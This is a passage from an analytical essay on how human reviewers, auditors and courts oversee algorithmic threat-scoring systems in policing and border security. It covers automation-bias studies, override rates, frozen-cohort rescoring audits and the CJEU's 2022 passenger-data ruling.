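Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested something closer to a threat score in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked people online to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. People who saw a risk score made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and they could not reliably tell when the score was wrong. Seeing the score also tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for White ones.

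Judges have more experience and more to lose than online volunteers. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field trial in which a judge making real decisions about release before trial received risk scores in randomly selected cases. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. This is evidence against blind obedience, but it comes from one judge, and the trial's design may have hidden some of the effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that such trials assume advice in one case does not affect the next. A judge who sees scores for half the defendants may start to judge the other half differently too.

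The largest experiment with working professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

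A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, so the warning made no measurable difference. On their own, they had slightly favoured women. They discriminated against women when they used the generic AI. When they used the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, but they still preferred Germans. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

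The professionals picked up the bias in the AI's bad advice, although they also overrode a lot of its good advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Because they overrode it so often, they earned no more than the people without it.

People may also accept advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who asked people to assess teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. People did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert, but they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, held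 soon after a scandal over discriminatory software in the childcare-benefits system. The scandal may have made the officials more careful. A police reviewer could therefore be sceptical of scores in general and still accept the ones that fit a prejudice.

### What officials do with scores at work

Interviews with officials are more reassuring. In *Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022), seven officers in an English police force described how they used a score that multiplies a person's estimated risk of reoffending by the harm of their past offences. They said they filtered the list to suit their own work, opened the case files behind high scores, and kept track of people the score had missed.

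In one case, a woman appeared on the force's most-wanted list because police had arrested her, along with about 20 others, in a murder inquiry, though they never charged her. A chief inspector did not recognise her name, checked the records and had her removed. In another case, a high score led someone to look again at a threat between two brothers, and the police put stronger safeguards in place.

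But the officers also felt that ignoring a score was risky, even though they had the authority to do it. The chief inspector feared that after a tragedy somebody would say, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" In meetings about whom to prioritise, officers had to justify decisions that went against the score. Following a wrong score wastes some time and may burden an innocent person, but an officer who ignores a correct one may have to explain a death.

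All seven were "power users" introduced by a manager, so they were probably more engaged than their colleagues. People asked about their own judgement are also unlikely to say that they don't use it. Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* has the same problem. It draws on interviews with front-line officials and found that most combined algorithmic tools with their own judgement, some ignored the tools, and few simply deferred to them. Interviews can show how officials check a score, but not how many errors they miss.

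### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

An agency may try to test whether its reviewers correct the machine by measuring the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the machine's result. By widely quoted estimates, Spanish police keep VioGén's automatic rating of a domestic-violence case about 95% of the time. Prison staff in Catalonia reportedly overrule RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, in about 3% of cases. Such low override rates could mean that the tools are good or that the reviewers are not paying attention.

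Let e be the share of flags that are wrong, c the share of wrong flags that the reviewer catches, and r the share of right flags that the reviewer mistakenly rejects. Then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × r

Two very different situations can produce the same 5%. The table's poor tool comes from Pollanen's pretrial example, where 11% of the flags were right. The other figures are invented.

| Situation | Flags that are wrong | Wrong flags caught | Right flags rejected | Override rate |
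|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, attentive reviewer | 5% | 80% | 1% | 5% |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewer | 89% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Poor tool, attentive reviewer | 89% | 80% | 1% | 71% |

The agency should worry if reviewers rarely override a tool that predicts rare violence no better than current tools do. But frequent overrides don't prove that reviewers are careful, as the personnel and banking professionals showed.

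The agency can tell an attentive reviewer from an inattentive one by mixing test cases with known answers into the reviewer's ordinary work, much as airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. If it plants 100 wrong flags, the attentive reviewer in the table will catch about 80 and the inattentive one about five. It should also plant correct flags, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

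Threat files make this harder, since nobody knows in advance who will turn violent. The agency can still plant errors of fact, such as an arrest that belongs to someone with a similar name. In the English force, one tick box separated suspects from witnesses, so a file with the wrong box ticked would be a realistic test. Such files test whether reviewers check the facts, but not how well they judge danger. The agency would also have to make sure nobody acted on a planted name.

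A software fault at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania created a similar test by showing call workers some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They may have done better than Green and Chen's volunteers because they also had details from the call, which an officer given only a name and a number would lack.

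### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Green (2021) later surveyed 41 policies that require human review, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, and argued that such policies can do harm. Green found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer any objection by promising that a person will check the output. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

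If a city council heard that most of a tool's flags would be wrong, it would probably reject the tool unless officers had to review the flags. A review requirement may lead the council to approve the tool on the assumption that officers will remove the mistakes, even if nobody has tested whether they can. European rules on airline passenger data rely on a similar assumption, requiring a person to review every automated match. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) argues that the EU's highest court overlooked automation bias when it examined those rules.

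Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any proposed human review works. The public would then have to review and approve both before an agency could adopt the algorithm.

One reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together* argues that it also provides accountability, since software cannot be liable for what it does, and can bring empathy into a decision. Owen's lawyer could question an officer in court about why he stopped Owen, and the officer might notice that Owen was on his way to a funeral. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't answer Green's complaint about blame, because an officer with 200 files to review in a morning can be held accountable for a mistake he had no real chance of catching.

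The hotline study is a stronger reply, because it shows that reviewers can catch wrong scores in real work. Green's claim that people cannot do the job is therefore too general. Another objection is that rejecting a tool leaves officers with their hunches, which may be worse and which no council ever approved. But neither point justifies approving a tool because of a review that nobody has tested. Green still seems right to demand evidence in advance, and planted cases are one way to get it.

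### How criteria can expand past a careful reviewer

Even a reviewer who catches every error in a file can miss criteria expansion. For example, the system flagged Owen's neighbour after retraining, although she had done nothing new. A conscientious reviewer would confirm the arrest and the contacts, check the arithmetic and approve the flag, because her file contains no mistake. The retraining changed the weight on police contacts, which her file doesn't show.

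Reviewers can miss a gradual change in the threshold in the same way. Suppose an agency lowers it by one percentage point each quarter, from 25% to 20%, and the number of flags per quarter grows from 1,000 to 1,600. Someone scored at 24% looks much like someone scored at 25%, so reviewers might keep rejecting 10% of flags. The override rate would stay the same while the number of people they confirmed as dangerous rose from 900 to 1,440 a quarter. If the reviewers' standards drifted as the Harvard students' did, they would come to see even people scored at 20% as ordinary cases.

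The extra flags also take up reviewers' time. A team with 500 hours a quarter can spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 files, but less than 19 minutes on each of 1,600. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research that time pressure can increase reliance on automated advice, so a growing number of flags could weaken the review that was supposed to limit that growth.

When reviewers find a faulty rule, they may fix only the case in front of them. According to Marciniak, the English score was supposed to count only offences that had led to a conviction or were still before a court. The woman in the murder inquiry had never been charged, yet the chief inspector said that her arrest had raised her score. Taking her off the list corrected only her result. If the same fault had raised the scores of the other people arrested, someone would have had to notice each case separately or trace the problem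 back to the formula.

People who review flags also don't see the people the system fails to flag. The English officers knew of a woman who received threats through the post and was later stabbed. Her case developed quickly and had no earlier history, so the danger did not stand out in the software. The aircraft experiments did not test this kind of error, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

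To catch expansion, someone has to review each update to the model as well as the individual cases. The simplest step would be to show reviewers the score each person would have had under the previous version. A reviewer who saw that Owen's neighbour had gone from 20% to 27%, with no new conduct in her file, would have a reason to ask why. Reviewers could also look at all the newly flagged people together, since some patterns may only be noticeable across many files. They would need a way to report problems to someone who could reverse the update.

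### Review designs with some support

The best-supported change to individual review is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations alone did. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so an agency that chose software based on officers' preferences might choose a less effective design.

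A milder version has had mixed results with language models. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested an extra button that people had to click to see a model's answer, and that reminded them how well they knew the topic. People consulted the model less, with little effect on their accuracy. But they also changed how often they consulted it on topics without the extra button, so a reminder meant to prevent over-reliance in one kind of case could affect others. The task was answering questions, which differs from assessing a person's file.

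Explanations alone are a weaker safeguard. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review which found that the most effective designs get people to check the output independently. It also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A screen that showed "high risk because of eight police contacts" might reassure an officer without giving him anything to check. A link to the eight records would let him see whether they were about the right person and whether any of the stops found anything.

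The organisation around the reviewer matters too. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector Developed* (2021), based on a close study of child-welfare caseworkers, concluded that algorithms can support professional judgement if the agency's resources, training and rules also support it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews wanted feedback on how their decisions had turned out and clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm. They also tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, so reviewers will probably confirm more flags if their police chief rewards them for it.

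Some evidence suggests that making people answerable for their decisions reduces automation bias, but the effect depends on what they have to answer for. In the English force, officers had to explain why they ignored a score, which made following it safer for them. An agency could also require a written reason for following a score, and protect officers who reject one after a proper check, even if the person later turns violent. This idea comes from the interviews, not a trial, but a force could test it by using the new rule in half its districts and planting the same wrong flags in all of them.

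## What auditors found and what an audit would have to measure

An agency that plants wrong flags to test its own officers also decides who sees the results. Outside auditors have less reason to hide bad results, and have examined several police and security systems in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. They mostly checked whether agencies protected their data, looked for bias and followed their own rules. A system could pass all those checks even if its criteria for who counts as dangerous widened every year.

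### Dutch auditors and a police crime map

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's public spending watchdog, tested nine algorithms used by government bodies against a set of basic requirements. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three met all of them. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so they would have struggled to say who had changed it. Two had outsourced an algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what.

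The police's Crime Anticipation System had several shortcomings, and the police did not check it for bias. It forecast where and when crime was likely, rather than giving anyone a threat score. But one of its inputs was the number of known suspects living near each 125-metre square, so a man's record could bring extra patrols to his neighbours' street. The police began phasing out the system on 1 December 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. That was more than three years after the audit, and the police attribute the decision to their own evaluation.

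The Netherlands Court of Audit's later report, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), surveyed 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The police had 23, more than any other organisation. The organisations had published only 5% of the systems in the public register, and had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half. The report adds that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. An auditor who starts from an agency's own list of risky systems may therefore miss some that most need checking.

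Journalists, not auditors, drew attention to a Dutch police algorithm that predicted which individuals would become violent. A version that the police say they stopped using in 2017 ranked people of Antillean, Moroccan and Somali background as higher risk than Dutch people, according to DutchNews.nl's *Police to stop using algorithm to predict violent behaviour* (2023). NL Times (2023) reported that the police had planned to re-test the later version's validity but withdrew it instead because they doubted it was useful.

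In February 2026, Dutch inspectors found that the probation service had been swapping the formulas for convicted people and suspects in its reoffending algorithm since 2018 (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The service uses the algorithm in about 44,000 cases a year to help decide whether someone is likely to reoffend, and judges use the resulting reports in sentencing. One of the service's tools also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners and left out serious psychological problems. The system was wrong 20% of the time, and in most cases the errors made people look less dangerous than they were.

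### London's Gangs Matrix

The Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify people at risk of committing gang violence or suffering it. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated it in 2018 (ICO, *Metropolitan Police Gangs Matrix*). Each of London's 32 boroughs ran its own Matrix. The ICO accepted the purpose of the database but found that the police applied the rules for it inconsistently (SCL, *Met Police’s use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998*, 2018). Almost nine in ten people on it were Black or from another ethnic minority (BBC, *Met Police's gangs database shared victims' data*).

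Unlike the Dutch auditors, who could only make recommendations, the ICO could give orders. Verdict reported that it gave the police six months to distinguish victims from suspects, improve their guidance and remove anyone who did not meet the criteria from the Matrix. The BBC's *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix* reports that the police later removed 374 people. The police accepted the findings but said the Matrix had saved lives.

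The removals show that a regulator can shrink a list by making an agency follow its existing criteria, but the number removed doesn't explain why those 374 people were listed. Some boroughs may have stretched the definition of a gang member, while others may have applied it properly but never reviewed old files, and these problems need different remedies.

### The terrorist watchlist and a board with one member

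The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified material, so it can check things that most outside auditors can't. It published a report on the terrorist watchlist on 23 January 2025. The main list held more than one million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. This fits the journalist Klippenstein's figure of 1.1 million much better than CBS's estimate of 2 million, and makes it less likely that the list doubled after 2017.

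The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed in March 2025 with 24 recommendations to seven agencies. HSToday's *GAO* explains that people can be listed through mistaken identity, or stay on the list after the reason for listing them no longer applies.

By then the board had lost most of its members. On 21 January 2025 the White House gave two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two days to resign, and dismissed them when they refused. The board normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. In April 2026 it had one, the Republican Beth Williams, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

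Its staff still publish reports, under rules the board adopted in October 2024 while it had a quorum. One report, from April 2026, largely praised Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. The staff worried that the FBI was searching these communications for Americans too rarely and could miss threats. PCLOB's *Events and Press* also lists an op-ed in which Williams urged Congress to renew the law. Laperruque, who works at a civil-liberties group, called the April publication a "BethCLOB report", while the board described its staff reports as professional. The staff may well be right about missed threats, and an audit ought to count them, but the board has only one member and so cannot publish a dissent.

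LeBlanc and Felten sued, and a judge ruled in May 2025 that their dismissal was unlawful. An appeals court suspended that ruling in July and later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

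The board's own case seems to have remained open. On 13 November, James (2026) was still urging the court to protect the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Four days later, an appeals panel considered the removal of members from two government boards, according to Birle (2026) in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*.

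### What was left of Banjo

Utah's state auditor had little left to examine. In 2019 the state's attorney general awarded a company called Banjo a $20.7 million contract for Live Time, software that would supposedly detect child abductions, shootings and accidents as they happened. KSL's *Audit* (2021) reports that Banjo suspended its data collection in April 2020 after details emerged of its founder's alleged involvement with a Ku Klux Klan group. The attorney general then asked for a review, but by then the system no longer held any Utah data.

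The Utah State Auditor's *Limited Review of Banjo* (2021) relied on a demonstration, interviews with emergency-call centres, and the system as it existed at the time. Banjo told the auditor's advisers that it used nothing that met the industry's definition of artificial intelligence. The advisers saw a dashboard that combined data from call centres, police agencies and traffic cameras. State officials had accepted Banjo's claim that the system helped solve a simulated child abduction, although a skilled operator might have been responsible for the result.

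The auditor also found a way that criteria expansion could happen. Banjo's staff wrote the queries that pulled records from the call centres' databases, and in theory they could have changed those queries without the centres knowing. A supplier in that position could add a new kind of data to a threat score without asking anyone. There is no evidence that Banjo did so, but checking afterwards would have been hard. The auditor's office has since advised Utah agencies to buy software whose value they can keep measuring, and to ask how a supplier trains, evaluates and updates its models.

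### Scoring the same people twice

An auditor can use frozen-cohort rescoring to find out whether criteria have widened. The auditor copies the files of a fixed group of people on one day, then runs every later version of the system on those copies. Because the people and their records stay the same, any change in who gets flagged must come from the criteria.

Suppose Owen Pratt's city scores 40,000 people in January and flags 1,000 of them, then scores 44,000 in December and flags 1,900. The police chief blames rising crime, and the chief's critics blame the software. An auditor who has both versions of the system and both sets of files can work out how far each side is right.

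| Files scored | Flags from January's version | Flags from December's version |
|---|---|---|
| The original 40,000 people, January files | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| The original 40,000 people, December files | 1,250 | 1,700 |
| 4,000 people added during the year, December files | 120 | 200 |

If the city had kept January's version, it would have flagged 1,370 people in December. New people account for 120 of the 900 extra flags, and new entries in the files of the original people account for 250. The other 530 come from changes to the criteria.

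With the frozen files, the auditor would find only 300 of those 530. Another 80 are flags on new people that January's version would not have produced. The remaining 150 arise because the new criteria and the new entries reinforce each other. This could happen if December's version gave more weight to police contacts and the police had also recorded more of them, as in Owen's feedback loop. A frozen cohort can therefore prove that the criteria have widened but understate by how much, so the auditor should also score the current files with the old version.

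The auditor can then separate what officials changed from what the software changed. Suppose that during the year an official lowered the threshold from 25% to 22% and the software also retrained itself. The auditor runs the new weights on the January files with the old threshold and gets 1,120 flags. Retraining therefore added 120 people, and the lower threshold added the other 180.

The system may also have caused some of the 250 flags from new entries. To find out, the auditor can delete the record of every stop that a flag prompted and run January's version again. If it now flags 1,100 of the original people instead of 1,250, the loop produced 150 flags without any change in the criteria. The auditor could not identify the Border Patrol's disguised stops this way, because the police record gives only a traffic offence as the reason.

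The auditor should count both the people a new version adds and the people it drops, because adding 400 and dropping 100 gives the same total as adding 300 and dropping nobody. Rescoring would also have shown whose scores changed when the Dutch police replaced the version that ranked people by background. If a list always contains the 200 highest scorers, its length never changes, so the auditor should look at the score of the person in 200th place. For software that flags unusual journeys, the auditor also has to hold everyone else's journeys constant, since they determine what is unusual. A language model may grade the same file differently on different days, so the auditor should have it grade each file several times.

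The table could still miss two kinds of expansion. If the city began scoring people whose only record is a traffic ticket, wider criteria would have brought in the 4,000 new people, but the table counts 120 of their flags as ordinary growth. The auditor therefore also has to compare the rules on whom to scan. A new database causes a similar problem unless someone can recover what it contained in January.

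Rescoring also can't reveal a mistake that has been there from the beginning. If the Dutch probation service had swapped its two formulas in the first version, every later version with the same swap would have matched it. To find that kind of error, auditors have to compare the software with its written specification.

### Records that make the audit possible

Rescoring shows that the criteria changed, but not who changed them or why. For that, the agency needs a log of every change to the label, data, weights, threshold and scanned population, including changes the software makes by itself. Each entry should give the date, the reason and the expected number of extra flags, and the responsible official should sign it digitally. If each entry also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, and somebody outside the agency holds a copy, nobody can alter an old entry undetected.

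A log can still omit a change. Auditors can check for this with the frozen cohort. If its flags change in a month with no log entry, someone has altered the system without recording it.

Each threshold also needs a named person with the authority to refuse a change. For software that updates continuously, that person could set a limit, such as suspending updates if flags in the frozen cohort rise by more than 2% in a quarter. But rises of 2% a quarter compound to 49% in five years, so the limit should also apply to the total change since the last full approval.

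An agency should publish how many people it adds to its list and how many it removes, because slower removals can make the list grow even if the criteria and the number of additions stay the same. If an agency adds 100,000 names a year and removes 10% of the list each year, the list settles at about a million. If staff shortages cut removals to 5%, it grows towards two million.

Expiry dates deal with this more directly. If every flag lapses after two years unless renewed, an agency that adds 100,000 names a year and renews none will have about 200,000 on its list. Staff shortages now help keep old names on the terrorist watchlist. With expiry dates, the same shortages would cause flags to lapse without review, including some on people who might be dangerous. An agency could reduce that risk by reviewing the most serious cases first. It should also require new evidence for each renewal, excluding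 any stop that happened only because of the flag.

Checking unflagged people at random shows whether an expansion does better than chance. Suppose customs officers find undeclared goods on 30% of the travellers flagged under the old threshold, 6% of those flagged only under the new one, and 5% of 1,000 unflagged travellers chosen at random. The 5% figure has a margin of error of more than one percentage point, so the extra flags may be no better than random selection.

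Agencies should probably keep such checks for common outcomes and brief inspections, because they reveal almost nothing about a danger as rare as terrorism.

### Secrecy, suppliers and dependent auditors

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to rescoring than agencies might suggest. An auditor with security clearance could run the test on the agency's computers and publish only that new criteria had added 530 people, which would not tell a smuggler which roads to avoid. The results of random checks and the numbers of entries and removals could usually be public too. The log and the names of the responsible officials could stay secret as long as the auditor saw them. Secrecy weakens expiry dates more, because people who don't know they are on a list can't complain when an agency keeps them on it too long.

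An auditor can rescore a cohort without seeing the supplier's formulas, since the test needs only the files and the resulting scores. But the old versions must still work. If a supplier withdraws an old language model or goes out of business, the auditor can no longer run December's files through January's version. A contract could require the supplier to keep each version available, and the agency could save the cohort's scores before every update in case the supplier fails to. The contract should also require the supplier to log its changes. Otherwise, the named official will answer for a threshold or database query that somebody else can change without a record.

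Every measure depends on the auditor's independence, because the auditor chooses the cohort, compares it with the log and publishes the result. An auditor who wanted to please the agency could pick people with very low scores and report truthfully that the new version had flagged hardly any of them. The auditor could also accept mass renewals of expired flags or choose unflagged people who were easy to clear. Selecting people at random and fixing the publication date would make this harder, but would not protect an auditor who might lose the job for publishing an unwelcome result.

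Agencies could reasonably object on privacy grounds, because frozen files have to be kept past their normal deletion date. Banjo's settings, for example, deleted data within 36 hours. If London's police had kept an audit copy of the Matrix, it would have included the people whose records the ICO told them to erase. The auditor could replace names with codes, hold the copy outside the agency and forbid officers to search it, but the data could still leak.

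Audits may also lead to the loss of useful systems. The Dutch auditors reported that after the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. The London police similarly defended the Matrix as a way to reduce violence. But rescoring does not require anyone to switch a system off, and a force that believes its new criteria save lives could use the results to show whom those criteria had added.

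Agencies may also need to widen their criteria quickly, for instance after an attack that reveals a new method. An official could then sign a change that takes effect at once and expires after 30 days. If the agency rescored the cohort during that time, whoever had to decide on renewal would know how many more people the change had flagged.

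## Court rulings and laws on who may set the criteria

An agency that voluntarily adopts change logs and expiry dates can drop them once they become inconvenient, unless a court or statute requires them. The ruling that deals most directly with software that changes its own criteria is a June 2022 decision about airline passengers by the Court of Justice (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

### The passenger-data ruling

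When somebody books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record, which can include the itinerary, seat, luggage and payment method. Under a 2016 EU directive, a unit in each country searches these records for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Its software compares the records with lists of wanted people and objects. The software can also apply "pre-determined criteria" to pick out people the police do not yet know about. *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) quotes the European Commission's example of a passenger who buys a ticket at the last moment, pays in cash and takes a route common in drug trafficking.

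The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, challenged Belgium's version of these rules in July 2017. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains that Belgium lets associations challenge a law directly, without finding someone it has affected. This is useful against secret criteria, because the people they flag rarely know they have a case.

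The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) upheld the directive but narrowed it in many places. In paragraph 194, the judges held that the word "pre-determined" excludes machine learning "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and the weight of each one. They reasoned in paragraph 195 that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the human reviewer cannot check the reason and the passenger cannot challenge it in court.

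Paragraphs 196 to 201 limit what the criteria may contain. They must not rely on characteristics such as race, religion, political opinions or health, and a neutral-sounding criterion must not put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. A rule that flagged everyone who ordered a halal meal would probably fail, even if it never mentioned religion. The criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime. They may draw on how people behave when they book and travel, and they must count circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as against. The Commission's example of a circumstance that might count in favour is having made the same trip every month for years. The unit must also review the criteria regularly, update them as circumstances change, and use its experience to reduce false alarms.

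The judges held that these requirements apply throughout the processing, not only when the unit writes or reviews a rule (paragraph 202). A person has to check every match for mistakes and discrimination (203), and must not pass it on unless it can support a reasonable suspicion (204). Each country has to give its reviewers clear rules (205) and objective standards for judging a match (206), and its unit has to document both the automated search and the human review (207). Authorities cannot base a decision that significantly affects someone on the automated result alone, and if the reviewer reaches a different result, the reviewer's takes priority (208). The authorities are responsible for the lawfulness of both the search and the review (209).

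Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage (paragraph 210). If a case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works, and so must the passenger, except where state security is at risk (211). The unit's data-protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national regulator may inspect them (212).

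The judges also held that EU law lets countries use the records only for the purposes listed in the directive. Belgium had allowed its intelligence services to use them for general monitoring. The judges added that a country cannot keep the records in a shared database that officials also consult for other purposes.

### A ban on machine learning or on unsupervised change

Lawyers disagree about how much paragraph 194 forbids. According to Rotenberg (2022), the judges set a firm limit on machine learning, which typically relies on statistical inference to make decisions about people. Thönnes (2022) argues in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* that the ruling is not, strictly speaking, a ban on self-learning algorithms. On this narrower reading, the ruling excludes software that can change its criteria without human involvement and software too opaque for a passenger to challenge. An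 agency could still use machine learning if people took part in the learning and the software's results could be satisfactorily explained. Thönnes, who had worked on a similar case against the directive for a German civil-liberties group, warned that security agencies could get round the prohibition by choosing "the right AI systems".

The narrower reading fits the text better, because the judges defined the excluded systems by what they can do without a person. But it doesn't settle what counts as human intervention. In Owen Pratt's city, an official chose only the date of the retraining that gave police contacts more weight and led the software to flag Owen's neighbour. If choosing a date is enough, the city could apply the same method to air passengers without breaking paragraph 194. A stricter judge would ask whether anyone had reviewed the new weight before it took effect. That test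 seems closer to the purpose of the ruling, since an official who approves a weight without seeing it has not determined anything.

A frozen copy of HART, Durham's model with 4.2 million decision points, would satisfy paragraph 194 because it never changes. It might still fail under paragraph 195 because nobody could explain why it had flagged a particular passenger.

Janneke Gerards, who wrote the Verfassungsblog article, calls paragraph 194 "rather ambiguous" but objects more strongly to the judges' trust in human judgement. The judges suggested that officers could base criteria on their experience of how suspects behave. But officers also stereotype, and the patterns they believe they have noticed can be just as stigmatising as a machine's. Gerards doubts that human profiling would produce fewer false alarms or be more transparent, and puts more trust in the procedural safeguards of paragraphs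 205 to 212.

This is a good objection to the idea that human authorship guarantees fairness, since the party officials in Xinjiang apparently wrote many of their criteria themselves. But paragraph 194 is also meant to ensure that somebody can be asked to defend a criterion. A prejudiced rule that an officer wrote and signed is easier to challenge than an equally prejudiced weight that nobody chose.

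Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), by Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, identifies two other gaps in the ruling. The judges accepted that the system produces a substantial number of false alarms but never said how many would be too many. They also left each country to decide what a human reviewer should do with thousands of wrong matches. Because dangerous passengers are so rare, a unit could follow every step in the ruling and still flag mostly innocent people.

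A later CJEU case suggests that the judges may look beyond the formal presence of a reviewer. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, they found that a credit score can itself be an automated decision, because "decision" has a broad meaning. That case concerned lending under general data-protection law, which does not govern police work. If the judges applied the same reasoning to police, a force that nearly always followed its scores could not defend itself by saying that an officer had confirmed them.

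### How governments have complied

Governments have been slow to apply the passenger-data ruling. In November 2022, members of the European Parliament were worried that some governments were trying to avoid complying with it, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*. More than two years later, the EDPB, which brings together Europe's data-protection regulators, still reported a "substantial lack of implementation efforts" in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). The EDPB wants each targeting rule to be based, before the software runs, on facts that could support a reasonable suspicion, and says that an officer's subjective expectation is not enough.

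The German federal government has published figures that show partial compliance. They appear in *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026), its answer to questions from the opposition party Die Linke.

| German passenger-data system, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Passengers scanned (frequent flyers count more than once) | 176,893,553 |
| Cases from comparison with databases | 242,427 |
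| Cases from patterns | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after human review | 100,406 |
| People found and confirmed to be the subject of a police alert | 12,819 |

The human review appears to be real. Staff passed on only about 41% of the cases. If the central unit's 100 staff had done nothing else, each would have reviewed about 11 cases per working day, which leaves far more time per case than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer described.

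The government did not say how many of the 4,615 pattern cases passed the review, or whether any of them led to a criminal. The 12,819 people were already the subject of an alert, so their cases cannot show whether the patterns work. Die Linke also asked how long each pattern had been in use, which would help show whether the unit reviews its criteria. The government declined to answer because the question referred to patterns "named in question 9", and question 9 did not mention any.

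Germany seems largely to comply with the CJEU's ruling that a country cannot keep every passenger's data beyond six months. In 2025, the German system automatically deleted about 586 million records at the six-month point. It kept about 399,000 with identifying details masked, and judges approved searches of the masked records in 330 cases.

Germany's position on flights within the EU is more doubtful. The CJEU allowed a country to scan all of them only for a limited time, during a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise, it must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports. By the end of 2025, Germany was scanning every incoming route from the rest of the EU and 235 outgoing ones. The government says it selects flights by assessing their risk. The EDPB accepts that a country might lawfully end up covering all flights if it has assessed each one, but Germany needs to explain convincingly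 why its selection leaves out no incoming route.

Germany scanned about 16% more passengers in 2025 than in 2024, and database matches rose by about 17%, so the extra matches seem to come mainly from scanning more people. The government is considering extending the system to other forms of transport.

### German and Dutch rulings on police and welfare data

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that contested police powers in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional. Both states had passed laws that let police combine their databases and search them for connections, and Hesse was using Palantir software to do it. The judges objected that the powers allowed very broad analysis without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. Police may still analyze data, but they need stronger reasons when they use more data or more revealing methods.

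The judges also singled out self-learning systems, which can develop their own patterns instead of applying ones that officers have chosen, and can then make predictions about people. They warned that the software could move further from its original human programming until the state lost control of it. They treated this as a reason for stricter legal conditions, whereas the CJEU excluded such systems from passenger screening.

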